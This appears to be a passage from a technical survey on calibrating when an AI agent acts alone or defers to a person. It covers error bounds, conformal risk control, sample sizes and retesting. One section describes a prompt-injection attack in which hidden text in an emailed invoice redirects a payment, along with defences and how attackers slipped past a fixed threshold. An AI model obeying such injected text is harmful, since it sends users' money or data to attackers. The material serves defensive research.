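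*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) uses the same score but calibrates on whole runs with deferral switched on, so the calibration includes the effects of deferring. If no setting passes its statistical tests, the agent defaults to never deferring, which limits the cost of the larger model but does not guard against mistakes. An agent that can delete files would need to default to always deferring.

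### Why a low error rate in calibration may not last

The obvious way to limit errors directly is to choose the loosest threshold at which the error rate on labelled cases meets the target. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested thresholds chosen this way on new questions. When Ministral 8B answered questions about biomedical research, entropy-based scores gave error rates well above strict targets.

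The main cause was that many answers had almost no entropy, and some of these were wrong. No entropy threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all score zero. This can happen even when the score ranks answers well overall. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844, yet many right and wrong answers scored near zero. Phillips and colleagues generally got closer to the target by adding a second score, from a classifier they trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right.

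A threshold can also fail to hold because its error rate on the calibration data was low by chance. If 5 of 100 accepted calibration actions are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 10.2% at 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes makes this more likely, because it favours thresholds that passed by luck.

Learn Then Test corrects for this. It starts by assuming that a threshold's true error rate is above the target, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration results would be improbable under that assumption. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared it with simpler methods on six datasets of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. The error rate exceeded the target in about half of the settings with the simpler methods and in 7.8%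 with Learn Then Test.

This protection requires a lot of data. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), the calibration sets contained 60 to 350 accepted cases. The observed error rate had to be below about 2–3% to show with 90% confidence that the true rate was below 5%. With only 60 cases, a single error was too many. For many of the rules tested, most runs produced no acceptable threshold, so the rule deferred every case, which meets any error target but saves no work.

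### How an average hides errors in one kind of argument

A threshold can meet its target and still be unsafe, because the target is usually an average. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from sets of options to other kinds of loss, such as the rate of harmful actions. *CORA* (2026) uses it to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies it separately to each kind of argument in a tool call.

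Hidden text can take control of part of an agent's action. For example, an emailed invoice might contain hidden text that gives a different bank account. The agent may properly take the amount from the email, but outside text should not determine who gets the money. Researchers studying these attacks use a score that compares each argument of a call with the outside text and with the user's request. If an argument resembles the outside text too closely, the agent restores a trusted value, abandons the call or passes it to a person.

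Each kind of argument has its own threshold and its own limit α on errors. If the calibration set contains n arguments of that kind, the method chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of corrupted arguments that the threshold would let through. The extra 1 treats the next argument as if it were an error. With 299 calibration arguments and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 2.

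This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the true error rate for any one set can exceed the limit. For example, 2 errors in 299 are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1% at 95% confidence. The limit also applies to errors as a share of all arguments, including those the agent blocks. If the agent lets half of the arguments through, a 1% limit allows errors in 2% of the ones it uses.

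A single limit on the average error rate across all arguments gives much weaker protection. In the test data, about 12% of arguments were targets, such as the recipient of a message or payment. If all the errors fell on targets, an average limit of 1% would allow errors in 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of them. On one benchmark, a single threshold kept the average error rate at 2.9%, under a limit of 10%, but let through every target that an attacker had changed.

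With a separate threshold for targets and an error limit of 2%, the error rate for targets was at most 0.3% with each of six models. However, the method lowered task completion in replayed runs, from 35.1% without any defence to 25.2% when it restored trusted values and 9.9% when it rejected every suspicious call. It also interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments. Rahman and colleagues found that a better score mainly reduces this interference, while calibration keeps errors within the limit.

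Rare arguments are harder to handle because the smallest limit the formula can support, even when k is zero, is 1/(n + 1). Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the formula could not support a limit of 1% for them. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, but a guarantee for the pool is again an average that can hide errors in the rarest of the three types. Arguments from the same run may also resemble one another, in which case n overstates the evidence.

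### Targets that no threshold can meet

Sometimes the agent makes too many mistakes for any useful threshold to meet the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much an agent must defer. Let μ be its error rate if it never defers, α the highest acceptable error rate among the actions it takes, and p the share of cases in which it acts. The actions it takes contribute at most αp to μ. The cases it defers contribute at most 1 − p, which would happen if its choice was wrong in all of them. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

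share deferred = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If an agent would be wrong 24% of the time without deferring, and the target is at most 10% errors among the actions it does take, it must defer in at least 15.6% of cases. If it would be wrong 42% of the time, it must defer in at least 35.6%. Only a more accurate agent or a looser target can lower this minimum, so it stays the same even with more calibration data or a better statistical method.

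An agent can achieve the minimum deferral rate only if its confidence score ranks every mistake below every correct action. The agent in the five-request example at the start was wrong on two requests, so it had to defer on at least 40% of requests to avoid all mistakes. It actually had to defer on 60%, because it was confident about one of the wrong ones.

Kotte tried to find thresholds for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or stricter. The most successful of three methods found a threshold that passed its test for 11.2% of the combinations. These thresholds held on new cases from the same dataset, with one failure in 409 over five random splits of the data. For extracting fields from text, where models were wrong about 3% of the time, the agent did not need to defer at all. On the hardest question-answering set, where the error rate was 80%, no threshold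 passed.

On another dataset, the thresholds missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 trials, and so did a version that adjusted its threshold as results came in. Kotte proves that this failure is unavoidable if the system learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts and conditions can change in any way. Such a system learns nothing from deferring, so it can find out whether its threshold is still safe only by acting and risking a mistake. A monitor that also learned the outcomes of deferred cases met the target in all 16 trials by deferring wherever it lacked evidence.

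When an agent asks for help, a developer can often check whether it would have acted correctly by recording the action it would have taken and comparing that with the person's answer. Actions the agent took alone are more likely to lack a correctness label, because nobody has checked them. A developer can fill this gap by having people review a random sample of those actions.

### Calibrated steps can make an uncalibrated run

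Most of these guarantees cover one decision at a time, but the user cares whether the whole task succeeds. Multiplying the confidence of the steps can give the wrong probability of success for the task, even if each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the outcomes of the steps can depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps that both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each confidence is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

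For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the true probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right result if each one is the probability that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, but step-by-step calibration does not supply those probabilities.

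Lin and colleagues compared the product of average per-step success rates with the share of runs that had no wrong step, using 512 runs of ALFWorld by Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan computed by an expert program, so two equally good moves both counted. Over the first 20 steps, the product was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no wrong step. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. With a deferral rule based on the product, the agent would have asked for help too often.

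Multiplying the steps' confidence scores can also overestimate the chance that the whole chain is correct, because any overconfidence in the steps compounds. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

Asking the model to predict the result of the whole run avoids multiplication, but the predictions can be overconfident late in the run. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted chance of success was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the ones still going near the limit are mostly failures, and the model's predictions did not account for this. A Llama model's predictions were 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high late. An older Qwen model and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also overconfident late in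 the run on questions that require facts from several documents.

A single calibration figure for all steps can hide this drift. For the older Qwen model, recalibrating on all steps together cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps, and note whether confidence was too high or too low.

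The same runs show why a threshold on single steps can miss the decisive mistake. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for the Llama model. Both models' stated confidence in that step averaged about 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would usually not have triggered deferral. The agents undid the damage in about six runs out of ten but completed the task in fewer than one in ten, because they had used too many steps. A count of the steps taken so far also predicted success better than the models' forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama.

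### A procedure for validating a threshold

These results suggest a procedure that a developer can follow before letting an agent act alone:

1. Collect tasks like those the agent will face, and decide which differences between actions matter to the user.
2. Divide the tasks into two sets, keeping all the steps of a run together.
3. Choose the score, the grouping rule and the threshold on the first set, with deferral switched on.
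4. Run the agent on the second set without changing anything.
5. Report the risk, the help rate and the cost for each type of action.
6. Repeat the test after any change of model, tools or users.

If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the second set, that set becomes calibration data and the test needs new tasks. According to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), a test may fail because the new tasks differ from the calibration tasks or because the score is too sensitive to small differences.

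The next table shows results for 1,000 test actions by a hypothetical office agent. Each question carries a penalty of 1, and the last column gives the average penalty per action from questions and mistakes combined.

| Action | Number | Help rate | Wrong, of those taken alone | Highest plausible risk (95%) | Cost of a mistake | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file | 700 | 10% | 19 of 630 (3.0%) | 4.4% | 4 | 0.21 |
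| Send a message | 250 | 40% | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 5.1% | 20 | 0.64 |
| Delete a file | 50 | 40% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 19.5% | 50 | 2.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 19% | 24 of 810 (3.0%) | 4.1% | | 0.43 |

Deletions cost 2.4 each, when asking every time would cost 1, even though the bottom row shows that the agent costs less than half as much overall as one that asks about everything. The developer should keep the threshold for moving files and make the agent ask before every deletion, at least until a larger test gives a better result.

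### How many actions to test

A test with no errors in 300 accepted actions puts the agent's true error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent actions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 actions gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.994%. A single error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% would then take about 470 actions in total, with no further errors.

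Only actions that the agent takes alone count towards the 300, so if it defers on 30% of cases, the test needs about 430 cases. If separate claims about five types of action are to hold together with 95% confidence, each claim needs 99% confidence, which takes about 460 actions of that type without an error.

Rare actions require deliberate testing. In Anthropic's records of deployed agents, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a developer would need 37,500 calls from ordinary use to see 300 irreversible ones, even if the agent never deferred. The developer can instead write test tasks that call for deletions or payments and run them in a sandbox, but the results apply to real use only if the tasks resemble real requests.

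The actions also have to be independent. Suppose 300 deletions come from 30 runs, and in each run the agent deletes ten files with a single pattern. If each pattern is right or wrong for all ten files, the test contains only 30 independent results, and finding no errors shows that the error rate is below about 10%. Counting one result per run avoids overcounting.

### Labels and helpers that may be wrong

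Labels must count equivalent actions as correct. Suppose a test compares each archive command with one reference command and marks 12 of 300 as wrong, but 10 of the 12 move exactly the right files. The measured risk is 4%, but the true risk is 0.7%. At a cost ratio of 50, acting alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 2%, so the bad labels would make the agent ask needless questions. Marking a wrong action as correct is more dangerous. For example, `2026-1*` would pass in a test folder without December's invoices, even though it would match those invoices if they were there. Labels should therefore be based on each action's effects in several realistic states, and people should review doubtful cases.

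The report should also count mistakes by the people who answer the agent's questions. In the office example, the agent deferred on 190 actions. If people answer correctly 95% of the time, those deferrals add 9 or 10 mistakes to the 24 that the agent made alone. A help rate that looks safe in a test with a perfect helper may not be safe with a tired one who approves everything. The test should use the people who will answer in actual use, and send them questions at about the same rate.

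### Testing again after a change

A new model can have a different built-in threshold and different scores, as the eight models at the start of this section did. A new tool changes what actions do, and new users bring requests that the calibration set does not represent. Changing the grouping rule changes every score that depends on it. According to Rahman and colleagues, if the chance of any event differs by at most d between the old and new conditions, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + d. This bound is rarely reassuring, because a developer seldom knows d, and a value of 0.05 would raise a 1% limit to 6%.

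An old threshold can make an agent defer too rarely or too often. When attackers in one of Rahman and colleagues' tests stopped leaving the harmful value in plain text, corrupted values got past a fixed threshold in 4.8% of all targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating brought the average down to 0.04%, but the score had become so uninformative that the method interfered with 84% of harmless arguments. The opposite failure occurred in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), where two models declined every question when a threshold from one set of exam questions was applied to another.

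Fixing either failure requires labelled cases from the new conditions. While collecting them, the agent can ask before every action of the affected type and record what it would have done. Each answer also labels a case for the next calibration set.
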